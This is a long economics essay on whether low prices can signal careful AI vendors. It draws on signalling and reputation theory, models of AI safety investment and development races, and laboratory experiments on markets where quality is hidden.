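Suppose the careful vendor spends $1.50 a unit and the careless one $2.20. If each unit sold brings either vendor 50 cents in future business, the lowest prices they can accept fall to $1.00 and $1.70, and the signal still works. Selling at a loss therefore doesn't break the signal if future business is worth the same to both. But if that future business is worth 10 cents a unit to the careful vendor and 90 cents to the careless one, their lowest prices are $1.40 and $1.30. The careless vendor can then charge $1.35, which the careful one can't match, so a very low price becomes a sign of carelessness.

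Carelessness may itself create future value, since a vendor that trains on its customers' confidential documents gets more out of each request than one that deletes them. But customers who discover which vendor is careful are likely to stay with it, which raises f_G. Yehezkel (2008), in *Signaling quality in an oligopoly when some consumers are informed*, notes that in Milgrom and Roberts's 1986 model, repeat purchases lead a high-quality monopolist to lower its price. A low price can then signal care even if care costs more. If the careful vendor spends $2.50 and expects $1.00 of future value, while the careless one spends $2.00 and expects $0.20, their price floors are $1.50 and $1.80.

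Buyers would need to know these future values as well as the unit costs. If they don't, they can't tell a careless vendor with an unusually high future value from a careful vendor with low costs.

### Repeat purchases and reputation

Heinsalu intends the model for things people buy rarely, such as cars, insurance and repairs. Companies buy AI services continually, and the leading theory of repeat purchases implies nearly the opposite advice about low prices.

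Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, developed the idea behind the $2.05 price calculated earlier, that a firm stays honest only if it earns enough on each sale to want its customers back. In their model, a firm chooses its quality afresh each period, and poor quality is always cheaper to make. Buyers therefore assume that a product priced below a certain level is of minimum quality, and refuse to pay that price even if the seller describes the product as good. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also finds that high-quality goods sell above cost, and adds that the premium repays firms for what they spent building a reputation.

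An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a formula for the price. Let c be the unit cost of the good product, c₀ the unit cost of the worst product the firm could sell, r the interest rate per period, and d the chance that buyers discover the true quality in any one period. The lowest price that keeps the firm honest is

P = c + (r/d) × (c − c₀)

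The price rises from $2.05 to $2.50 if buyers have only a 10 per cent chance of discovering the truth in each period, using the earlier costs of $2 and $1 and an interest rate of 5 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the price rises to $7.00. Shapiro mentions safety features as something buyers may find hard to judge even after buying the product. A law that raised the minimum standard would reduce the premium, because a cheating firm would save less. If the worst legal product cost $1.50 to make, the $7.00 price would fall to $4.50.

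The insurer choosing between a $3 vendor and a $4 vendor would get conflicting advice. The $3 vendor might be cheap because it is careful, or it might have too little profit at stake to stay careful. Which advice applies depends on whether c − c₀, the amount a vendor saves by being careless, is positive or negative. If care lowers the full unit cost because accidents are expensive for the vendor, c − c₀ is negative, and the vendor gains nothing by cheating and needs no premium to stay honest. If carelessness saves money, a vendor needs a margin to protect, and buyers should be wary of a vendor without one.

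*Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) adds firms that differ in how cheaply they can produce high quality. Suppose a skilled vendor can provide a safe service for $2 a unit, an unskilled one needs $3, and either can provide an unsafe one for $1. At a price of $2.05, the skilled vendor would keep its service safe, but the unskilled vendor would provide the unsafe one and make $1.05 a unit before buyers found out. The skilled vendor can distinguish itself by first spending $1.05 per unit of capacity on something conspicuous that it can't resell. An unskilled vendor that did the same would make no profit before its customers left.

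The skilled vendor here can provide safety at a lower cost, but it can't prove its skill with a low price because an unskilled vendor can always undercut it by leaving safety out. Whether low prices can reveal careful AI vendors therefore depends on how the full unit cost of a safe service compares with that of an unsafe one, not just on whether some companies are more efficient than others at making their systems safe.

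Klein and Leffler point out that money spent on equipment a firm can't resell can also serve as collateral, because the firm loses the equipment's value when its customers leave. A trained model fits this description better than the chips it runs on, which the vendor could rent to somebody else. They also find that firms with growing sales need a smaller premium, since they have more future business to lose. But if buyers know when a firm will stop selling, no premium can keep it honest. The firm would cheat in the last period, so buyers would not pay for quality then. That would leave the firm nothing to protect in the period before, so it would cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

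Frequent purchases don't make an AI vendor accountable if the harm takes years to surface. A buyer may send a system a million requests without finding out that it leaks data once in ten million. AI services look like the repeat-purchase markets of Klein and Leffler when faults are obvious, but are closer to the single purchase in Heinsalu's model when faults are rare or delayed.

### Buyers who can test for themselves

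Some companies employ people who can test an AI system by attacking it, while most rely on what others tell them. Yehezkel models a market with both kinds of buyer. Two firms have the same unit cost, and both know which of them is better. All buyers know that one firm is better, but only some can tell which, and the rest have to infer it from prices and advertising.

When few buyers are informed, the better firm charges less than it would if everyone were informed, even though it has no cost advantage. The worse firm would be tempted to copy a high price, because uninformed buyers would then split between the two firms and neither would have to compete hard for them. A low price removes that temptation, though the better firm also has to spend money on advertising to prove it is better. When a moderate share of buyers are informed, copying a high price costs the worse firm more, because informed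 buyers won't pay it for the worse product. The better firm then charges more than it would if everyone were informed. When most buyers are informed, too few uninformed buyers remain to be worth persuading, so the better firm charges the same price as it would if everyone were informed.

This gives a second way that low prices could signal care, and it holds even if care saves the vendor no money. But it requires each firm to know its rival's quality. Earlier work found that competing firms signal with high prices, which Yehezkel attributes to the assumption that each firm knows only its own quality. AI vendors can test one another's public services much as an expert buyer can, but they can't inspect a rival's data handling or internal controls. The argument is therefore stronger for faults that show up in a model's answers than for those that don't.

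Yehezkel finds that both kinds of vendor can charge the same price only while the share of informed buyers is below a certain threshold. However, both vendors earn most when that share is in the middle, so even the better one may prefer to leave some buyers uninformed.

### Warranties, audits and disclosure

A price cut is an expensive way to signal quality, because the vendor gives up revenue on every sale. Heinsalu notes that a good firm will use another signal if it is cheap enough, and will then charge what it would if buyers could see its quality.

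In the previous section's single-vendor example, a careful monopolist charges $4.80 to show buyers that it is careful, and earns about $3,265. If buyers could see its quality directly, it would charge $7.50 and earn $3,750, so it would pay up to about $485 for an audit that convinced them. A careless vendor that passed the same audit would do best by charging $9.00, and would earn $2,400 instead of $1,225. The audit is therefore sure to convince buyers only if passing it would cost a careless vendor more than $1,175.

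Noisy evidence doesn't replace the price signal in Heinsalu's analysis. If buyers see the evidence before the price, it changes their estimate of whether a vendor is careful, but a careful vendor still gains by removing the remaining doubt with a low price. Benchmark scores and safety reports are probably noisy evidence, because a careless vendor can often produce good ones. Vendors that can't be caught out by an audit may also spend too much on disclosure. Daughety and Reinganum cite a 2005 model by Levin, Peck and Ye in which two competing firms can pay to reveal their quality, and do so more than is best for society.

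A low price can be evidence of care when it comes with a warranty, even if safety raises a vendor's costs. Suppose the careful vendor's service costs $2.50 a unit to provide and the careless vendor's costs $2.00, so the careless vendor can undercut it. Both then promise to compensate customers for leaked data, and the payouts average 10 cents a unit for the careful vendor and $1.20 for the careless one. Their full unit costs become $2.60 and $3.20, so only the careful vendor can make money by offering the warranty at $3.00.

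Klein and Leffler caution that warranties are costly to write and enforce, and Shapiro cautions that they are incomplete. For example, a washing machine that should last ten years may be guaranteed for only one. After a data leak, an AI buyer might have to show that the leak came from the vendor's system and not from its own staff. The vendor might worry that customers with a warranty would take less care of their data. A vendor that expects to be bankrupt before claims arrive can offer the same warranty without expecting to pay them, so buyers would also need evidence that the vendor could pay.

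## How price competition affects careless vendors and spending on safety

In the costly-search example, undercutting pushes a careless vendor's price down to $3.01 for a unit that costs it $3.00, and the vendor sells nothing unless its rival is careless too. Its expected profit of $1.75 has to cover all costs not included in the unit cost, such as offices, salaries and training its next model.

Heinsalu sees something similar in the American car market. Toyota, whose cars are among the cheapest to buy and maintain, earns more per car than Detroit's three big manufacturers. Competition left the Detroit firms with roughly zero profit, and the US government rescued Detroit carmakers during the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis hurt all kinds of firms, so the rescue is weak evidence for the model, but it shows that a firm making little or no profit doesn't always close.

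### What a careless vendor can do

A vendor in this position can leave the market, become careful, cut corners that buyers can't see, or sell at a loss.

Leaving the market makes sense for a vendor if closing would save more than it earns by staying. Closing would save salaries and any chip rental the vendor can cancel, but it would not recover the money spent on training the current model. A careless vendor with a finished model and a small staff might therefore keep selling at $3.01 for years but never train a successor.

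Heinsalu does not model the choice to become careful, but the two versions of his model indicate what it would be worth. When buyers see every price, a careful vendor expects to earn $1,200 if its rival has a 50 per cent chance of being careful, but only $240 if that chance is 90 per cent, because two careful vendors compete away most of their profit. A careless vendor earns nothing either way. If becoming careful costs $600, it is therefore worthwhile only if the rival's chance of being careful is below 75 per cent. Being careful is more profitable when search is costly, because a careful vendor keeps its own 400 customers whatever its rival does. It then earns at least $1,200, so a cost of $600 would not deter any vendor.

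A careless vendor may be more tempted to cut safety measures that buyers can't see. Suppose it drops a safety filter that costs 20 cents a unit and expects this not to increase the compensation it pays. Its full unit cost falls from $3.00 to $2.80. It can now charge $3.00, the price at which buyers take a vendor to be careful, and expects to sell about 597 units at a profit of 20 cents each. Its profit rises from $1.75 to about $119, and its customers get a service that is even less safe than before. If buyers learned that vendors did this, a careful vendor would have to charge $2.80 to be recognised as careful. Dropping the filter is no longer profitable if it adds 20 cents or more a unit to the compensation the vendor expects to pay.

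To sell at a loss, a vendor needs customers who will be worth more later and investors who are willing to wait. A vendor close to bankruptcy may try it anyway, because its owners gain if it works and its creditors bear much of the loss if it fails. Cutting corners requires neither patient investors nor new skills, so it is probably the response to price competition that buyers should worry about most.

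Heinsalu's basic model excludes all four responses because no vendor in it can change kind. Undercutting therefore changes who makes the sales, but not how safe any vendor's product is. In the costly-search example, careful vendors are half of all vendors but make about 77 per cent of the sales, compared with 50 per cent when both kinds charge $4.00, so the average unit sold is safer.

### Why some vendors stay careless

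If care saves money on every sale, as the low-price signal requires, it is puzzling that any vendor is careless.

Differences in skill are one explanation, in line with Heinsalu's argument about good management. A badly run vendor doesn't know how to make its system both safer and cheaper, which is different from deciding that safety is a bad investment, and it doesn't learn how by losing sales to a careful rival. But this explanation weakens as skills spread. Engineers change employers, and badly run companies also have access to published methods for protecting customers' data.

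Safety work may also have a fixed cost that only a large vendor can recover. Suppose a safety programme costs $2 million a year and lowers the compensation a vendor expects to pay by 10 cents a unit. The programme saves the vendor money if it sells more than 20 million units a year. A vendor that sells 5 million would spend $2 million to save $500,000, so it stays careless. If a larger, careful rival then undercuts it, its sales fall and the programme becomes even less worthwhile. Price competition can therefore keep a small vendor careless until it leaves the market.

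Heinsalu gives further reasons why larger firms might offer higher quality. Large producers often have lower unit costs and improve with practice, and a large insurer is less likely to fail and costs less to run per policy. Regulation can strengthen this link if inspectors check firms with large market shares more often, because a low-cost firm that wins customers with low prices then has more reason to improve its quality.

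A new vendor may not know what its carelessness will cost. If claims arrive three years after the sales that caused them, a two-year-old company has no claims to learn from. It may believe that its unit cost is $2.00 when the full figure is $3.00, and set its price accordingly. Buyers would then mistake it for a careful vendor, although it did not intend to deceive them.

### When spending on safety lowers unit cost

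*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that choose how much to spend on safety. One company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose customers or pay a fine. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

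An agency's unit cost is

a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, from the provider and the agency together. The term a is what a unit would cost if the training were perfect, and b determines how much accidents add to that. The exponent β describes how quickly accidents become rarer as n grows.

Let A be the profit an agency loses when its own unit cost rises by $1, and let λ be the price of one more batch of data. Accidents cost the agency about A × b/n^β, so an extra batch saves it βAb/n^(β+1). The agency stops buying data when that saving has fallen to λ, which gives a target of

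n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Suppose β is 1, b is $1, a batch costs $100, and A is 1 million. The target is then the square root of 10,000, or 100 batches, which cost $10,000 in total. Accidents add 1 cent to the cost of each unit. If larger fines raise b to $4, the target doubles to 200 batches. Accidents become half as frequent, but each one costs four times as much, so they add 2 cents to the cost of each unit instead of 1.

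If the provider has done the equivalent of 60 batches, the agency adds the remaining 40. If the provider has done more than 100, the agency adds nothing. Extra safety work by the provider therefore replaces some of the agency's spending but never reduces the total.

Rivalry leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency that lowers its unit cost by spending on safety earns more on its existing sales and also takes customers from other agencies. Taking those customers is a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry.

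More rivals can still reduce what each agency spends, because each one has fewer sales on which to save. Tsoy measures how similar the agencies' services are on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.8, with β equal to 1, two agencies each aim for about 29 per cent more safety data than would maximise industry profit. With five agencies, the excess is about 91 per cent, but each agency's target is about 20 per cent lower than with two. So each of the five agencies spends more than it would if they all coordinated, but less than it would with only one rival.

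Five agencies also spend more than is best for firms and consumers together by Tsoy's main measure of welfare, but that measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. In an extension with unequal firms, an agency with a lower basic cost sells more and so has more to gain from safety, which supports the explanation based on scale. When β is 1, four times the sales leads to twice the safety data.

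### The company that supplies the model

The AI vendors an insurer might choose between correspond to the provider in Tsoy's paper, not to the agencies that pay it fees. In the paper's main model, the provider has no competitors and pays nothing when an accident happens. It gains from safety only because agencies will pay higher fees for a safer model, and it gets only part of that increase through negotiation.

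Suppose more safety training would cost the provider $30,000 and save each of five agencies $10,000. If the provider charges a subscription and has half of the bargaining power, the training would raise its fees by only $25,000 in total, so it doesn't do the training, even though the six companies together would have been $20,000 better off. The agencies would pay more as a group, but each negotiates separately and pays only for its own benefit. With ten agencies, the fees would rise by $50,000 and the provider would go ahead. Adding agencies can therefore lower total safety training at first, because each agency does less, and raise it later, because the provider does more.

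Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. As long as agencies find it hard to switch, competition lowers the providers' fees without changing safety investment. If switching were free, the providers would undercut one another until they earned nothing from serving customers and left the market. As in Heinsalu's basic model, competition between AI vendors can lower prices without lowering safety, although Tsoy assumes that the vendors earn enough to stay in business.

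Tsoy's results cover frequent, modest failures such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become rarer as safety data accumulates. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, for which a company may have no small accidents to learn from and may be unable to pay for the damage.

Companies can spend too little on safety even without rivals. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. They share the revenue, which rises with safety, but each pays for its own safety work. In one example, each unit of safety adds 1 unit of revenue, and raising safety by x costs x². If the two companies split revenue equally, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5, and earns a profit of 0.1875.

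If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the developer stops spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway and can barely afford to do it alone. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to 0.0049, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. If the regulator instead requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. The companies could have agreed to this without a regulator, but either would have gained by breaking the agreement. Tsoy finds no case in which regulation reduces safety in this way, and attributes the difference partly to modelling competition and bargaining directly.

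### When safety work takes time

In models of a race to the bottom in standards, safety work slows a company down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

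A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. The number e measures how much the team minds losing. Suppose there are N teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/N, and in those cases the cut adds x to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance when

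s = μ/(eN)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If two teams minded losing only half as much, they would choose full safety.

Adding teams doesn't always make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful and only weak ones take risks. With e equal to 0.5 and μ equal to 6, the chance of disaster is about 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

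*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from the technology's arrival. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

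*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing. A company that speeds up improves its chance of commercial leadership and bears only part of the extra danger. When three companies race in the paper's scenario, the most dangerous period of development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, the period takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. A racing company will accept another month's delay only if the reduction in danger is about 33 times what the common rule would require. The contest for leadership accounts for about nine-tenths of that requirement.

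Gan's figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies devote half their computing power to research. The companies' payoffs don't include revenue from customers, so the model can't show how a price war would affect safety.

There is limited experimental evidence that people behave as racing models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 172 pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback if they won or tied.

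Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Both findings were exploratory. The researchers had planned to test whether participants took fewer risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent instead of 60, and they found no difference. Participants also had no customers and did not set prices.

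### Why rivalry can push safety either way

In both Tsoy's model and the racing models, competition gives a company an extra reason to do whatever takes business from its rivals. Tsoy's travel agencies win customers by lowering their unit cost, and safety training helps them do that, so competition leads them to spend more on safety than is good for the industry. In Gan's race, companies win by arriving early and safety work delays them, so competition makes them move too fast.

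The same AI vendor can face pressure to do more safety work of one kind and less of another. Suppose it could spend $400,000 on better protection for customers' data, which would lower expected compensation by 2 cents on each of 50 million units, or $1 million in total. The work saves more than it costs and delays nothing, so the vendor does it, and price competition gives it a further reason to. The vendor could also spend two months testing whether its new model would help someone build a weapon. If the delay would lose it $5 million of sales and the tests would lower expected compensation by only $200,000, it has a financial reason to skip them. Its prices could fall and its data protection improve while its weapons testing got worse.

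The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two problems that affect weapons testing. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on third parties or is hard to trace, and a company that delays a release for more tests may lose market share to a less cautious rival.

A danger large enough to ruin the companies themselves can instead lead them to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each earn more as their own AI becomes more capable and less as their rival's does. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms develop at full speed, and by 5 per cent if both go only as fast as safety research allows. Going slowly together is then more profitable than racing together if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 5 per cent a year. Each firm may still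 be tempted to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they study when the risk is low, that either racing or restraint can be stable when the risk is intermediate, and that only restraint is stable when the risk is high.

Restraint is also harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about one another's capabilities. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to what others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any time, so a firm that can see its rival's progress can slow down without the rival getting ahead unnoticed.

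## Experiments and market studies on price and hidden quality

A low price can reassure buyers only if they work out which vendors could afford to charge it. Economists have set up small markets, in laboratories and online, to study how people respond to prices when quality is hidden. Participants earn real money from their choices.

### AI systems that all cost the same

Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with AI systems. Each of their 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 15 per cent. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 per cent of the time. Every correct answer earned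 30 coins, worth about 10 cents.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and a new set of ten appeared after every decision, so participants could not stay with a system that had worked. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw each system's score on an accuracy test, which was high for every good system and for one in three bad ones. Another 30 participants, who faced nine bad systems, also saw the quality of the data behind each system and could identify the good one with certainty.

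Showing participants the test scores cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a bad system by about 91 per cent when three systems were bad, 60 per cent when six were and 55 per cent when nine were. Participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, because three of the four systems with high scores were bad.

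The scores had no clear effect on how often people delegated. With or without them, participants delegated about 60 per cent of decisions when three systems were bad, 48 per cent when six were and 33 per cent when nine were. These rates were far from those that would have earned participants the most. With three bad systems, a person who saw only names and picked at random would be right 67.5 per cent of the time, so most people should have delegated everything. With nine, that person would be right 22.5 per cent of the time, so almost nobody should have delegated anything. Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and feedback after every decision barely corrected them.

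Participants who could identify the good system with certainty delegated 58 per cent of their decisions, compared with 33 per cent among those who saw only names, and got about three more answers right in every ten. But they still made 42 per cent of the decisions themselves, and as a result each got about five fewer answers right over the session. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and a lingering distrust of AI may explain this.

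Participants in this experiment gave up the chance to answer the question themselves whenever they used a system, whether it was good or bad. Because price could not vary with quality, the results show how much users gain from recognising quality, but not whether they could recognise it from a price. Erlei and colleagues also assume in their theory that good systems cost more to supply, in which case a low price would not be reassuring.

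In this experiment, weak evidence of quality moved users from bad systems to good ones but brought in no new users, while conclusive evidence also brought in new users. In Heinsalu's costly-search model, the first price cut is profitable because it attracts buyers who would not have bought from a vendor of unknown quality. A careful vendor's price cut might therefore win few customers if it is only weak evidence of quality, unless buyers can compare the vendor with its rivals.

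### Buyers who went to the cheapest seller

Huck, Ruchala and Tyran (2007), in *Pricing and Trust*, let sellers set their own prices. They divided 288 people into groups of four sellers and four buyers, who traded for 30 rounds. In each round, a buyer could take a safe item worth 20 points or buy one whose quality the seller chose after the buyer had committed. A good item cost the seller 25 points more to supply than a poor one and was worth 25 points more to the buyer. Buyers could see the quality each seller had supplied in every earlier round.

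When buyers could choose among the sellers, prices fell quickly. Buyers paid an average of about 43 points overall and about 41 in the second half of the experiment, close to the allowed minimum of 40. Eighty per cent of the risky items they bought were good, compared with 94 per cent in groups where buyers could also choose their seller but the researchers fixed the price at 55.

Buyers who saw different prices went to the cheapest seller 85 per cent of the time. They went to the seller with the best record only 58 per cent of the time, and often that seller was also the cheapest. Huck and colleagues call this an obsession with low prices. They attribute it partly to the fact that a buyer loses little on a poor item when prices are low, as the payoffs at the two prices show.

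| Points earned | Price of 43 | Price of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who gets a good item | 42 | 30 |
| Buyer who gets a poor item | 17 | 5 |
| Buyer who takes the safe item | 20 | 20 |
| Seller who supplies a good item | 13 | 25 |
| Seller who supplies a poor item | 38 | 50 |

At a price of 43, a buyer who gets a poor item is only 3 points worse off than with the safe one, so the risk is worth taking if the chance of a good item is above 12 per cent. At a price of 55, that chance has to be above 60 per cent.

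This explains why buyers took the risk, but not why they ignored the sellers' records. A good item is worth 25 points more than a poor one at any price, so it is worth paying 2 points more to a seller who is at least 8 percentage points more likely to supply a good one. By that standard, many buyers probably gave too little weight to quality.

The sellers' incentives fit Klein and Leffler's theory that firms need a profit margin to stay honest. A seller gains 25 points by cheating one customer. That equals the profit on one later honest sale at a price of 55, but on about two at a price of 43, so a seller with low prices has less to lose by cheating.

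Buyers still earned more on average when sellers set prices (1,058 points) than when the researchers fixed them (831), because the savings from lower prices outweighed the extra poor items. Competition also improved quality. In groups where a computer assigned buyers to sellers, so that sellers could not compete for customers, the average posted price was about 60 and only 60 per cent of the items sold were good.

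In the competitive groups, good items sold for slightly less than poor ones, at an average of 42.42 points against 44.35. The price was not a signal in Heinsalu's sense, although the pattern resembles the one in his model. A seller who planned to cheat could charge 42 and make 37 points on the sale, while an honest one would make only 12. The price difference may come from timing. Prices fell over the first 12 rounds, while the share of good items rose from 75 per cent in the first half to 89 per cent in most of the second, so a disproportionate share of the poor items sold early, when prices were higher.

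Huck, Lünser and Tyran also find, in the related article *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods*, that price competition makes the market less efficient because buyers neglect reputation. A 2013 discussion paper with the same title adds that buyers attend less to quality, and get less of it, when the fixed price is too low. A low price can therefore harm quality even when it is fixed and sellers cannot undercut one another.

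### Sellers who cut their prices after cheating

Buyers of AI services often can't tell what they need or whether they got it. Economists have studied this problem with a game that resembles a visit to a garage. A customer's car has a minor or a serious fault with equal probability, and only the garage can tell which. A basic repair costs the garage 2 and fixes only minor faults, while a thorough repair costs 6 and fixes both. A working car is worth 10 to the customer, who later learns whether it runs but not which repair the garage did. Each garage posts a price for each repair, and it can do the basic one but charge for the thorough one.

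Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, had 256 people play this game in groups of four sellers and four customers. Customers could identify each seller, so they could return to one or avoid it. Over the first nine rounds, while a good reputation was still worth having, sellers skimped on 28 per cent of serious faults when the researchers fixed the prices at 4 and 8, and on 61 per cent when sellers set their own prices.

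Sellers used low prices to make up for bad records. They charged an average of 7.30 for a thorough repair before they first skimped on a serious fault, and 6.04 afterwards. Customers went back to sellers who had cheated them more often than when prices were fixed.

The discount was probably too small to make going back worthwhile. A seller who always skimps leaves half of its customers with a car that doesn't run, which costs them an average of 5 each, and the price cut saves them only 1.26. Many customers seem to have treated a falling price as compensation, though in this market they should have taken it as a warning.

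When sellers set their own prices, letting customers see how each seller had treated other customers as well as themselves did not reduce skimping. The rate was 63 per cent with this information and 58 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Customers who had the information paid slightly less, and sellers were more likely to charge them for a thorough repair they had not received. Mimra and colleagues conclude that the extra information made price competition fiercer. When prices were fixed, the information seemed to reduce cheating, though that difference was not statistically significant either.

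The experiment can't show whether sellers in the competitive markets cheated because prices were free to move or because prices had become so low. When Mimra and colleagues repeated it with fixed prices of 3 and 7, sellers still skimped on only about 30 per cent of serious faults. But customers in the competitive markets paid about 5.3 on average, well below 7. At that price, a seller who always charged for a thorough repair but gave each customer the repair they needed would make about 1.3 per customer, while one who always skimped would make about 3.3.

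In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) used the same game with 936 people to compare 16 sets of rules. The table gives the results for four of these sets, in which customers could not tell one seller from another or check which repair they had received. Under "liability", the rules prevented sellers from leaving a serious fault unrepaired. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that customers and sellers achieved.

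| Rules | Average price paid | Serious faults left unrepaired | Efficiency | Customer's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller per customer, no liability | 7.08 | 53% | 18% | 1.00 |
| Competing sellers, no liability | 5.35 | 73% | 13% | 1.21 |
| One seller per customer, liability | 7.77 | none | 84% | 2.12 |
| Competing sellers, liability | 5.42 | none | 92% | 4.56 |

Competition lowered prices by roughly a quarter to a third whether or not sellers were liable. Customers who paid about 5.4 under liability always got a working car. Without liability, customers paid nearly the same, but those whose car had a serious fault usually didn't get it fixed. They would have earned more by staying out of the market, which paid 1.6 a round. Whether a low price was a good sign in these markets depended on what the rules allowed sellers to leave out. Similarly, a buyer of AI can't tell whether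 a vendor's lower price is a good sign without knowing which safeguards that vendor is free to drop.

Liability in this experiment made cheating impossible. That is much stronger than liability in any court, where a seller pays some of the damage if a customer can prove it. The results therefore give an upper limit on what liability can do. Letting customers verify which repair they had received was much less effective, because a customer who knows that a garage did a basic repair still doesn't know whether the car needed more. Where each customer faced a single seller, efficiency was 16 per cent with verification and 18 per cent without.

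### Prices that identified honest sellers

Some sellers in the 2011 experiment were honest although it cost them money. With no liability, no competition and no way to check the repair, 27 per cent of sellers gave every customer the repair they needed in all 16 rounds. Prices could therefore help identify honest sellers if honest and dishonest sellers charged different prices.

Dulleck, Johnston and colleagues (2012) tested this directly in *The Good, the Bad and the Naive*, concentrating on sellers who charged 6 for a basic repair and 8 for a thorough one. At these prices, if the seller is honest, buyer and seller each gain 4 from the repair of a minor fault and 2 from the repair of a serious one. Sellers chose this pair of prices about 30 per cent of the time, four times as often as any other pair.

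Sellers who charged these "fair" prices were about 14 percentage points more likely to give customers the repair they needed, or about 10 points after allowing for how high the prices were. Customers were also about 20 points more likely to accept these prices than others.

Sellers who charged fair prices were more honest because honest people chose those prices, not because the prices changed how sellers behaved. The prices could have had such an effect if, for example, a seller with a decent margin felt obliged to do a decent job. To separate this effect from signalling, the researchers ran the game again with a computer choosing prices at random. Sellers who received the fair prices were then no more likely to be honest than those who received other prices. The link also disappeared when the researchers compared each seller's rounds at fair prices with the same seller's other rounds.

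This is the best evidence from these experiments that people can use a price to judge a seller they know nothing else about. But the price that reassured them was fairly high, since only about 7 per cent of the prices offered for a thorough repair were above 8. When sellers set their own prices, customers were about 6 percentage points more likely to get the right repair for each extra point in the price of a thorough repair. A customer who looked for the cheapest offer would on average have found a worse seller.

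The signal was also weaker than Heinsalu's, because nothing prevented a dishonest seller from charging 6 and 8. Dulleck and colleagues assume that clever dishonest sellers do charge those prices to pass for honest ones. The prices are informative only because other dishonest sellers believe that everybody cheats and so see no point in looking fair. If they learned otherwise, honest and dishonest sellers would charge the same prices, and customers could infer nothing from them. In Heinsalu's model, by contrast, a careless vendor that understands the signal perfectly still can't afford to copy it.

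The two experiments on fixing prices in the repair game seem to conflict. Mimra and colleagues found less cheating when the researchers fixed prices. In the 2012 study, customers were about 7 percentage points less likely to get the right repair when a computer set prices. Mimra and colleagues attribute the difference to reputation. Their customers could recognise sellers and return to those who had treated them well, whereas customers in the 2012 study met a random seller each round and could judge sellers only by their prices.

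AI buyers know which vendors they are dealing with, so they are more like the customers in Mimra's experiment. But those customers learned within a round whether the car ran. When faults take years to surface, buyers learn little from a vendor's record, and the vendor's price may be one of their few clues.

### What the laboratory sellers could not do

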